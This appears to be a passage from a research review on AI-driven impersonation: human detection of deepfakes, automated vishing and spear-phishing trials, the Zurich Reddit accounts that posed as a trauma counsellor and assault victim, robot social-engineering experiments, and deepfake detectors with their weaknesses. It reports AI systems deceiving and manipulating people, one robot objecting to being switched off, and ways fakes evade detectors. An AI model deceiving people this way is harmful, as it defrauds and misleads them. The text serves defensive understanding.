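Experience with AI may help with voices more than with text. The judges most familiar with AI got 78.8% of the spoken dialogues right, and the least familiar got 64.2%. Jones and Bergen found that knowing about language models or using chatbots often gave no consistent benefit with text.

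### Faces and video

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Alexander Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers. People's overall accuracy was about 56%, and the margin of error included 50%, the score expected from guessing. The average covers text, sound, images and video from several generations of software, so it is mainly useful as a historical record.

People find it especially hard to tell synthetic faces from real ones in still images. In studies reviewed in *Is this real?*, accuracy ranged from chance to 65%, and in several of them participants rated synthetic faces as more real than photographs. Participants were also overconfident. For video, accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%.

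How often people detect a fake depends partly on its quality. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* reports that people caught 71% of poor deepfakes but only 24% of good ones. In other work, people accepted 60 to 75% of real videos as real and accepted good deepfakes about as often, so their d', a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was close to zero.

Better generators should push more video towards that result. Most published tests used software that has since been surpassed, so the higher accuracy figures probably overstate how well people would do with today's best fakes. The tests also used finished clips, whereas someone posing as a police officer on a video call has to produce the fake live while responding to the victim, which leaves less chance to remove mistakes.

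Nearly all these volunteers knew they were looking for fakes. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* also tested people who had not been told. The researchers showed one group five genuine videos and another group four of the same videos plus a deepfake, then asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. About a third of each group said yes. When the researchers told people that at least one video was fake, only about a fifth picked out the deepfake and nothing else.

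### Whether people do what the machine asks

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, treats the Turing test as a measure of deception because the judge comes to believe something false. The judge only records a verdict based on that belief, but in other experiments researchers have given people something they could hand over.

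*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024) describes an automated caller that used a language model to extract information over the telephone. In a trial with 240 people, about half disclosed something sensitive, including some whom the researchers had warned about such calls. The participants had agreed to be in an experiment, so they had less reason to protect the information than an employee at work would.

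Phishing trials measure whether people click on a link in a deceptive email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants among four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient, 54% for emails that AI had researched and written without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. The groups were too small to show that AI and experts are equally effective, but both did much better than generic emails.

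The AI gathered accurate and useful personal information about 88% of the participants from the public internet. How an impostor uses such details may also matter. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that telephone fraudsters are more persuasive when they are selective in using vague or sensitive information.

Clicking is only a first step, and click rates vary widely. In a 2025 trial that Heiding ran with Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on phishing emails that chatbots had written. The trials did not test whether recipients thought the sender was human. Recipients might have clicked just as readily on a convincing message from a company's automated system.

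### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The forum's users did not know they were in an experiment. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. To support their arguments, some accounts claimed to be a trauma counsellor, a victim of sexual assault or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

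The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They also wrote that forum users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. If so, the accounts passed for human for months among people who read arguments closely. The draft never went through peer review, and the comparison with human commenters was loose because nobody had randomly assigned people and machines to the same posts.

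The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint. They objected that the users had not consented, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the system had inferred users' age, sex and politics from their earlier posts to tailor its arguments. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's old discussions without experimenting on its users. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

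The researchers replied that telling users would have made the test unrealistic, that a person had checked every comment for harm before posting, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. They admitted breaking the forum's rule. The university gave the lead researcher a warning, and the team decided not to publish.

The moderators' objection stands even though disclosure would have spoiled the measurement. A false trauma counsellor can harm someone looking for a real one's advice, even with a polite comment. The false counsellor is the closest parallel in these experiments to a false police officer, because the account claimed a professional status it did not have. But it asked readers to reconsider an opinion, which is a much smaller request than asking them to send money.

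### How a real call differs

Listeners in experiments are calm and have nothing to lose. The friends who played the human rounds of Wellyanto and colleagues' game competed for $10 a round, and the Finnish players had a chance to win a €50 gift card. The Miami student who received the false jury-duty call believed she faced thousands of dollars in fines, and the caller told her not to hang up. Fear and urgency make it harder to notice odd pauses or flat intonation. A spoofed number, which makes the victim's phone display a real police station as the caller, is another reason to believe the voice. The phone line probably also hides some of the faults that are audible in a clean recording.

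People targeted by a real impersonator can do things that most experiments forbid. The volunteers who judged voice clones could not ask the speaker a question, call the speaker back or play the clip to a friend. The Australian who got a call about cryptocurrency from fake police officers became suspicious and hung up. The student who tested the GitHub code protected the project without knowing that his opponent was a machine.

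Some of these differences raise the risk of becoming a victim and others lower it, so nobody can work out the share of victims from a laboratory result. A listener who is fooled by 80% of clones may still lose nothing if he always calls the station, while the ability to detect most synthetic voices may not stop someone from losing everything to a human caller.

None of these experiments had a machine phone people and claim to be a police officer. An ethics committee would have good reason to hesitate over such an experiment, since it would frighten people with a threat of arrest. Researchers could make it safer by recruiting volunteers weeks in advance, telling them that a test call might come, and asking only for a harmless invented code. If they randomly assigned volunteers to a human or an AI caller, and had the caller claim to be from either the police or a survey company, they could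 separate the effect of using an AI from the effect of claiming to be police. They would also need to record how many people hung up and called the real police station.

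## Experiments with robots that ask for access or give orders

The experiments described so far used text, recordings and telephone calls. Other researchers have had robots ask strangers to open locked doors, question people about their private lives and lead them away from fire exits. People could see that all these robots were machines, but many still did what the robots asked.

### A robot at the dormitory door

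In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would help an unidentified robot through a door that opens only with an access card. On several evenings in March 2016, a small wheeled robot waited at the locked doors of student housing at Harvard and asked passers-by in a synthetic male voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" A hidden operator drove the robot, watched through its camera and chose its few replies. The doors closed too quickly for the robot to slip in behind someone, so a person had to hold the door open or press the wheelchair button.

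Sometimes the robot stood inside and asked to be let out. At other times it stood outside and asked to come in, either undisguised or as a courier for Robot Grub, a fictitious food delivery company. As a courier, it carried a box of cookies and added, "I am making a delivery." There were 72 encounters with 108 participants, mostly students, who arrived alone or in groups of two to five.

| Robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
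|---|---|---|
| To leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, undisguised | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, as a food courier | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The disguise had a large effect on people who were alone. Those who met the undisguised robot often said they could not tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the courier thought it was delivering cookies. The courier came closer to impersonation than any other robot in these experiments because it falsely claimed to work for a company, though it did not hide that it was a robot. The researchers added the logo, the cookies and the spoken explanation all at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them persuaded people.

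Booth and colleagues also concluded that people on their own were as likely to let the robot in as to let it out, because the difference between the two rates (19% for in, 40% for out) was not statistically significant. The samples are too small to support that conclusion. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 43% for letting it in and from 17% to 69% for letting it out, so people may well be warier of letting a robot in.

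Groups may have helped more often partly because one willing person is enough to open a door. If each person would help with probability p, and members of a group decide independently, the chance that a pair helps is

1 − (1 − p)² = 1 − (13 ÷ 16)² ≈ 34%,

using the rate for people on their own. Groups actually helped 71% of the time, so people probably also influenced one another. Booth and colleagues think that group members felt reassured by company and kept their doubts to themselves. However, if the true rate for people on their own were 43%, pairs would help about 67% of the time without any such influence.

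### What suspicious people did

In 15 of the 72 encounters, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and people helped it anyway in 13 of those. When nobody mentioned a bomb, people helped in 29 of 57 encounters. The idea was plausible because Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that somebody else, such as the security guard, would deal with the danger.

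The interviews may explain part of this odd result. According to the paper, the researchers asked helpers what concerns they had and asked those who refused why they had done so. The helpers therefore had a more direct prompt to mention a bomb, and some may have thought of it only after opening the door. The difference between the two groups also fell just short of statistical significance.

Some people did protect the building. One backed away from the robot and used another door about 20 metres away. Another shouted for the security guard, who knew about the experiment and let them both in. A member of one group asked the robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card. The robot only repeated its request, and the group let it in. Booth was troubled that only one person had considered whether the robot was authorised to enter, according to *automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's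 engineering school.

The experiment does not show that a robot is better than a person at getting through a locked door, because no human stranger made the same request. People can be very good at this. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

Robots were also a novelty at Harvard in 2016. Many participants stopped to film the robot, and one said she had let it in only so she could share the video. People who pass delivery robots every day might ignore a robot's request to be let in, or hold the door out of habit.

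Cyware's *Researchers Analyze the Potential Security Risks in Social Robots* describes a later, off-campus test by the security company Kaspersky of what a hacked social robot could talk people into, including letting it into restricted premises. Kaspersky reported that about 40% of staff at a building in Ghent, Belgium, let the robot through a secured door, and that people readily accepted it when it carried a pizza box. This gives the Harvard result some support, although the robot was still a novelty and Kaspersky did not set out to repeat the Harvard procedure exactly.

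### Personal questions from a robot

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) tested a robot that asks for information. They used iCub, a childlike humanoid robot from the Italian Institute of Technology, and modelled the experiment on the usual stages of social engineering.

Each of the 61 Italian participants was alone in a room with iCub. The robot began with small talk that included questions about the participant's date of birth, boss's name, siblings, pet and Facebook username. The researchers based many of these questions on the ones that websites use to reset passwords. Ninety-two percent of participants answered every question, and three people declined to answer a few. Participants rated the questions as unintrusive and said they would have told a person much the same.

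The participants then had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50. iCub gave accurate hints whenever they asked, and they relied on it more as the eggs became harder to find. The 37 people who found all five received an unexpected offer to double their money by finding a sixth egg, but they would lose everything if they failed. iCub encouraged them to try, and all 37 did. Only 16 found the egg. Afterwards, 23 of the 37 said the robot had influenced their decision.

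The gamble is weak evidence of the robot's influence. Aroyo and colleagues did not offer it to anyone without the robot's encouragement, so nobody knows how many people would have gambled anyway. The stakes were low, and some participants said they were just enjoying the game. The answers to the personal questions are more worrying, although people who have signed a consent form at a research institute have good reason to think their answers are safe there.

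Five participants said they felt more open with iCub because a machine cannot have hidden motives or judge them. But a machine's operator can have hidden motives, and in this experiment a researcher was watching through a concealed camera and deciding when the robot should speak.

### Following a robot away from the exit

The best-known evidence that people follow robots too readily comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

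All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it do its job badly, for example by leading them into the wrong room. Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), reports a total of 42 volunteers, mostly college students, including those in smaller follow-up tests. In one of these tests, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

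The researchers thought the robot may have become an authority figure to people under time pressure. It had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and several participants said the sign made it seem more legitimate. A police badge on a robot might have the same effect.

But following a robot does not prove that someone trusts it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers acknowledged that the volunteers might have followed the robot because they sensed they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought the experiment required it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, add that people in an unfamiliar burning building may feel they have no choice but to follow a robot.

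Weerawardhana and colleagues tested this idea by asking people why they would comply. In one pilot study, 46 people watched videos of robots making requests, and in another, 50 people considered the same requests online. The requests were to follow a robot out of a building during a fire alarm, to hand over a driving licence or other identification, and to unplug the internet cable of a cleaning robot that had supposedly malfunctioned.

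| Request | Video of a robot with a humanlike upper body | Video of a small wheeled robot | Online study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 93% | 79% | 94% |
| Hand over identification | 25% | 38% | 26% |
| Unplug another robot's cable | 66% | 88% | 32% |

Most people would follow a robot out of a fire but would not give it their identification. One participant in the online study said following the robot was the only option because they had no idea where else to go in a fire. The results suggest that obedience to a robot in an emergency is a poor predictor of what people would do if one stopped them in the street and asked for their papers.

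The share of online participants willing to hand over identification rose only from 26% to 38% when they learned that a security guard had deployed the robot. One participant said the robot could be lying. All these figures are based on what people said they would do, and people may behave differently with a robot in front of them. People cooperated far more with iCub in person, but it asked for spoken answers rather than a document.

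A robot's mistakes also seem to matter more when people are not in a hurry. *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, on the Criminal Law Library Blog, describes an experiment in which errors by Pepper, a humanoid robot about the height of a child, made people less willing to accept its recommendations. Georgia Tech notes that people in computer simulations, without a realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. An impostor's robot might therefore work best on a frightened person who has little time to think, as telephone fraud does.

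### Robots that give orders

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) at the University of Manitoba tested whether people would keep obeying a robot when they wanted to stop. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, an experimenter told people to rename hundreds of computer files by hand. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old man or a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, and both were called Jim, according to Discover. People obeyed the man considerably more, but some still carried on with the tedious task when the robot told them to.

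*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to other robots, including one that people knew was remote-controlled. About half the participants continued under a robot's direction even after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether it seemed to act by itself, and they think its perceived authority matters more. That authority may have belonged to the researchers, since people who agree to take part in a university experiment may feel obliged to them.

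A field experiment in Sydney avoided this problem because the participants did not know they were being studied. On two Sunday afternoons, a robot with two arms stood in front of a building's exit and played a security guard. It told people the exit was closed and they should use another one 30 metres away. When the robot only spoke and held a sign, 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. When it had no sign but rose up and spread its arms at anyone who kept coming, 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed.

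A difference of this size could be due to chance, and the sign may have helped the calmer robot. Still, the result does not support the idea that people are more likely to obey a more threatening robot. It also shows that many people will follow an order from a machine whose authority they cannot check, at least when obeying means walking 30 metres.

Another robot, an android built to look exactly like the well-known roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, drew its authority from him. In Japan, 16 people took a lesson from the android, believing they were assessing a robot teacher. It asked them to do increasingly improper things, such as going behind a curtain they had been told to avoid, logging in to a computer to delete records and shredding papers marked as confidential.

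The researchers scored each response from 0 for refusing to 1 for obeying immediately, with partial credit for people who obeyed only after the android repeated itself. The average score was 0.9 for requests the researchers considered socially appropriate and 0.75 for the others. But nobody received the same requests from an ordinary-looking robot, so the experiment cannot show that the android's resemblance to Ishiguro made people obey.

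### Levels of humanlike deception

These robots differed in how humanlike they pretended to be. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes four levels of anthropomorphic deception, its term for design that misleads people about a machine's human qualities.

| Level | What the machine claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
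| 0 | Nothing human | A robot vacuum cleaner that does not speak |
| 1 | A humanlike surface, while making clear that it is a machine | A humanoid that says, "I am just a robot" |
| 2 | Aims of its own, leaving people to imagine feelings behind them | A cleaning robot that calls itself "just a poor cleaner" |
| 3 | A self with emotions, beliefs or desires, which amounts to claiming to be a person | A companion chatbot that says it loves its user |

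Babel and colleagues apply the framework to an experiment in which a Pepper robot welcomed people to "my study" and supervised them. They put the robot at level 2 because it spoke as if it were in charge but did not claim to have feelings. By the same reasoning, the Harvard courier would also be at level 2, since it gave its name as Gaia and said "I am making a delivery" without mentioning its operator.

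A robot's claims about its feelings can influence people even when they know it is a robot. In an experiment that Babel and colleagues discuss, a small humanoid tried to change people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It influenced them much more when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision. World Economic Forum (2018) describes another experiment in which a robot objected to being switched off. People took about three times as long to decide, and 13 of them left it on.

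The levels describe what a machine claims about itself, whether or not people believe it. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" would reach level 3 even if it fooled nobody. The framework is a preliminary proposal, supported by argument but not yet by tests.

The scale does not cover false claims to hold an office. A robot that said, "I am just a robot, and the police have sent me to collect your keys," would be at level 1, the most honest level for a machine that talks, even if the police had not sent it.

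### How close robots come to passing as people

The android copy of Ishiguro looked lifelike. It blinked, moved its neck and matched its lips to its speech. But it stayed in its chair, a researcher chose its sentences, and a curtain hid the computers that ran it. The participants knew beforehand that it was a robot, so the experiment did not test whether it could pass for the professor.

Humanoids that can walk usually look much less like people, though some now move convincingly. In November 2025 the Chinese company XPeng cut open the leg covering of its Iron robot on stage, because viewers of an earlier demonstration had suspected that it was a person in a costume. They had not mistaken it for an ordinary passer-by.

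A robot would need a convincing face, natural movement and quick conversation to pass as an officer at close range. None of the robots in these experiments had all three. A lifelike android might do better behind a desk, in poor light or on a video call, but a fraudster who only needs a video call can use a deepfake without paying for a robot.

### Genuine and counterfeit police robots

Some police forces already use robots, so a robot can represent the police without looking human. New York's police began using Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in 2023. In February 2025, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company EngineAI joined officers on patrol in Shenzhen. That April, Thai police stationed a robot with cameras at a festival in Nakhon Pathom. These robots mostly carry cameras, inspect dangerous places or attract attention, and human officers still make the arrests.

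As people get used to such robots, a criminal could make a counterfeit by buying a commercial robot and putting police markings on it. The disguise might not need to be elaborate, since a logo, a box of cookies and a short sentence were enough to get a robot through a locked door in the Robot Grub experiment. As with the forged police card in Jeju, few people would know what a genuine police robot looks like.

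A criminal could also take over a genuine robot. Booth and colleagues cite earlier research showing that attackers could seize control of household and surgical robots. In September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let a nearby attacker take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. These findings show that some commercial robots have been vulnerable, but not that anyone has hijacked a police robot to deceive the public.

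A hijacked robot would be harder to recognise than a counterfeit, because its markings and serial number would be real. It would resemble the stolen police email accounts that criminals have used to send false data requests. But the criminal would have to keep control of the robot, and its owners could notice that it was missing, track it or switch it off. A counterfeit has no owner to raise the alarm, but anyone can call the police and find out that they did not send it.

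None of these experiments used a robot with police markings. The Sydney guard came closest, and it asked people only to use a different door. Researchers could repeat that experiment with three robots, one unmarked, one with a private security firm's markings and one with police markings, and vary the request from a short detour to showing identification. They would need the police to agree, and a site where people are used to robots would reduce the effect of novelty.

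## Detecting an impostor and verifying a claimed identity

Someone who gets a suspicious call, supposedly from the police, can examine the voice for signs that a machine made it, or check where the call came from, for example by ringing the police station. Examining the voice may show that it is synthetic, but this check would miss a human fraudster and wrongly flag a real officer who speaks through software because of an illness. Ringing the station shows whether the call came from the police, even if the voice is synthetic. The same two kinds of check apply to an email or a face on a screen.

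### How a detector learns

A deepfake detector is a program that scores how likely a recording or picture is to be fake. Its developers train a neural network on thousands of examples labelled genuine or fake until its scores separate the two groups. The network may learn to detect an odd pattern in the high frequencies of a voice, or a faint flicker around a face, without being given a list of faults to look for. The developers then set a threshold, and the detector flags any recording or picture that scores above it.

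Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also raises the false alarm rate. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine items flagged. A perfect detector has a rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

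A detector works only on fakes that carry the traces it learned, and a new generator may leave different ones. It may also have learned a shortcut. If the fakes in its training set happen to begin with shorter silences, for example, it can score well by measuring silence. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the apparent progress on standard tests to shortcuts. Fraudsters can also alter a file to evade detection. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which such alterations defeated detectors that otherwise did well.

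Text gives a detector even less evidence. OpenAI withdrew its text detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. It was least reliable on passages under 1,000 characters, which would include most text messages. Many text detectors look for predictable wording, which is common in official letters whether a person or an AI wrote them.

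### What a telephone line removes

Telephone systems and calling apps compress audio with codecs, which discard detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, often including traces of synthesis. For instance, a line that takes 8,000 samples a second carries nothing above 4,000 hertz, so any trace at higher frequencies is lost. Calling apps also suppress noise and echo, which can remove some of the remaining traces.

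Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, looked for features of speech that withstand compression. They screened 36 and found four that separated real from fake speech strongly, all measures of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract. Compression harmed a detector that used only these four much less than one that used all 36. But the four-feature detector was worse on clean speech, with an equal error rate of 17.0%, and its 22.9% on compressed speech was hardly better than the 23.5% of the detector that used all 36.

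Neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress and rebuild speech, disrupt deepfake detectors more than ordinary codecs such as MP3 do, according to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). Some voice generators use the same kind of network in their last stage, so a genuine voice sent through a neural codec can pick up traces of synthesis. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that two neural codecs at low data rates mainly caused errors on genuine speech. If a phone network used such a codec, a detector might flag a real officer who had a poor connection. Kim and colleagues trained a codec to preserve the evidence that detectors use, which helped several of them, but it can help only on networks that adopt it.

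In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and synthetic speech through seven calling apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded what arrived. A detector trained on the original files made more than twice as many errors on the transmitted speech. Training it on paired recordings of each sentence, before and after transmission, halved its average error on transmitted speech to 6.8%.

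Detectors trained on eight public datasets had overall error rates of 34% to 50%. Most did almost as badly on the original files as on the transmitted ones, so unfamiliar material seems to have raised their error rates more than transmission did.

### From the laboratory to the field

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in detecting synthetic speech. Earlier rounds used recordings of about 100 speakers in an echo-free room. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth round, which used recordings of more than 4,000 speakers made on many kinds of equipment. Contributors also tuned their fakes to fool sample detectors. Two detectors that had done well in earlier rounds had equal error rates of 29% and 36% in this one. The best entry, which used networks already trained on other speech, reached 2.6%.

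The 2.6% figure depends on choosing the best threshold after seeing the answers. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, the same entry would have accepted every fake as genuine, because its scores were on a different scale. Entrants did not have to use the organisers' scale, so the detector may still be good. But a telephone company has to choose a threshold before it knows which calls are fake.

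*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), tested detectors on real-world material. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, either on the social network X or to TrueMedia, a non-profit detection service. The AUC of freely available detectors was 45% to 50% lower than in their original publications. AASIST, one of the detectors that struggled in ASVspoof 5, fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

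The best commercial detectors did better, with 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers could not tell from a recording's source whether it was real, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. But people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves, so the collection is harder to classify than everyday media. Background music lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18%, and a fraudster can easily add music.

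In the *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025), 12 teams submitted detectors without seeing the test recordings. The organisers disguised some of the fakes by adding car noise or echo, or by playing them through a loudspeaker and recording them again. The top team caught about half as many disguised fakes as unaltered ones. Its false alarm rate was 5% to 8%, but false alarms could be more common on real calls, because a telephone line alters every voice and the organisers altered only the fakes.

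The closest test to a fake police call comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 people role-play honest and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using ten voice generators. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the leading detector caught 88.2% of fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. A small detector trained on a mixture that included fakes from real phone calls beat detectors about 90 times larger trained only on standard datasets. The results are encouraging, but Microsoft tested its own systems on private recordings of people acting.

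Video detectors have had more trouble with new generators. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested nine detectors on silent five-second clips of people speaking, made with seven recent generators. The detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.70. On a subset of the clips, retraining that detector on clips from one new generator raised its average AUC from 0.76 to 0.82, but retraining it on clips from another lowered the average to 0.72. Because the test clips were wholly synthetic, the results apply better to a fake video of an FBI leader making an announcement than to a live call in which a fraudster uses software to replace their face with someone else's.

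The table shows how far results fell within five of these tests. The rows use different measures, so they cannot be ranked.

| Test | Measure | Easier material | Harder material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 36 features | Equal error rate | Clean speech: 9.5% | Compressed speech: 23.5% |
| Xue and colleagues, trained on original files | Equal error rate | Original files: 5.4% | Transmitted speech: 13.8% |
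| Trapeznikov and colleagues, top team | Fakes caught | Unaltered: 79% | Compressed or processed: 67%; disguised: 39% |
| Chandra and colleagues, best free video detector | AUC | Older test sets: 0.96 | Items from 2024: 0.63 |
| Shykula and colleagues, DFD-FCG video detector | AUC | Altered faces: 0.94 | Wholly synthetic clips: 0.50 |

One remedy is to retrain detectors continually. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a system from their company, BitMind, that rewards some participants for making fakes and others for catching them. In the company's own tests, updates raised the AUC from 0.864 to 0.936 on videos from generators that an older version had not been trained on. The company also tested its detector on the videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. Its AUC of 0.82 was higher than the best commercial result on that benchmark, but at a false alarm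 rate of 1% it caught only 24% of the fakes.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes with a false alarm rate of 2%. In 100,000 calls there are 100 fakes, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 genuine calls, which is 1,998. The share of alarms that are right is

95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%.

This detector classifies 98% of all calls correctly, but more than 95% of its alarms are false. At the error rates in the Microsoft test for fakes fed directly into the phone, about 8% of alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, a detector that catches 95% of fakes would need a false alarm rate below about 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the Microsoft test.

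As fakes get rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggests that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake in realistic conditions. At a rate of one in a million, only about 1 in 21,000 of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be correct.

Competition rules can hide this. The ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed that 1 recording in 20 is fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine voice. Their scoring formula weights the error rate on genuine voices, relative to the error rate on fakes, by

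(1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 1.9.

If only 1 call in 1,000 is fake, the same formula gives a weight of about 100. A threshold that scores best in the competition would raise far too many false alarms on an ordinary phone line.

An alarm is still useful as a reason to check. It raises the chance that the call is fake from 0.1% to 4.5%, which justifies taking a few minutes to ring back but not making an accusation. If the call already had a 1 in 10 chance of being fake, an alarm raises that to 84%. The alarm has to come quickly, because the money may be gone before anyone can examine a recording. *SENTRY* (2026) proposes a detector near the point where calls enter the network, intended to give a result within the first seconds.

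### Visible faults and live challenges

In a July 2026 warning about false FBI videos, the FBI tells people to look for distorted hands or feet, unrealistic jewellery and inaccurate shadows, but concedes that AI-made content is often hard to identify. Extra fingers were a good clue when image generators regularly drew them, but developers work to remove well-known faults, and the advice can keep circulating after a fault is fixed. Someone who counts five fingers on each hand may then trust a fake more than if they had never looked.

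The remaining traces may be invisible to people. In *DF26*, volunteers called clips from one generator fake about as often as they called genuine clips fake. Several software detectors separated the same clips from real ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.8.

On a video call, a person asked for money or information can challenge the caller to turn sideways, pass a hand across their face or press a finger into a cheek. A program that puts another face on the caller has to track their features and redraw them many times a second. A hand or a profile view hides some of those features, so the false face may blur or slip. In *Gotcha*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2023) tested eight challenges and found that they visibly degraded the live deepfakes of the time.

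Developers can train their software on the same gestures once they become known, so these challenges will become outdated too. A bad connection can also blur a real face, and a caller who doesn't want to comply can say that the camera is broken. Even a perfect challenge would establish only that the face belongs to the person on the call, so the Australian fraudsters who called from a staged police office could have passed by turning their heads when asked.

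### Calling back and code words

Calling back works against synthetic and human voices alike. The steps are simple:

1. Hang up without confirming any personal details.
2. Find the organisation's number somewhere the caller did not suggest, such as an old letter.
3. Ring it, preferably from another phone.
4. Ask whether the organisation made the call, and why.

An Interpol campaign reported by Cyprus Mail recommends the same approach and warns that a familiar face or voice does not prove identity. People looking for a phone number or website should be wary of advertisements in search results. The FBI says sponsored results for its complaint centre usually lead to imitators.

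Someone checking a call from a "Detective Harris" learns more by asking the police station whether Harris rang them today than by asking whether Harris works there. If a receptionist confirms that a Detective Harris works at the station, that only shows the name is real.

A successful call back shows that someone at the organisation's real number vouches for the caller. The check can fail if the call never reaches that number. On some landlines, a fraudster could stay on the line after the victim hung up, play a dialling tone and answer the next "call", so it is safer to call back from a second phone. In 2024, the security firm Zimperium described Android malware called FakeCall that redirects calls meant for a victim's bank to fraudsters. A dishonest employee could also vouch for an impostor. Calling back still makes impersonation harder, because the fraudster has to intercept the call or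 have an employee's help as well as sound convincing.

A code word suits people who know each other. A family agrees on one in person, and anyone who rings to ask for emergency money has to say it. The word shows only that the caller knows it, so it stops being useful once a thief reads it in a message or an impostor hears it, and the person receiving the call should never say it first. A householder and an unknown detective have no code word, but organisations can offer a similar check. The British bank Monzo shows customers in its app whether one of its staff is on the phone to them, and a police force could do the same for people with open cases.

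### Signed calls

Fraudsters can display a police station's number because some calling systems let the caller choose which number appears. The STIR/SHAKEN standards make this harder. The caller's telephone company adds a digital signature covering the calling number, the number called and the time. The recipient's company checks the signature against a certificate, and the phone may display a tick or the word "verified".

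The signature includes one of three ratings:

| Rating | What the caller's telephone company claims to know |
|---|---|
| A | Who the customer is, and that they may use this number |
| B | Who the customer is, but not whether they may use this number |
| C | Only where the call entered its network |

The system depends on telephone companies assigning these ratings honestly. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice and displayed somebody else's number. Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A rating and later paid a $1 million penalty.

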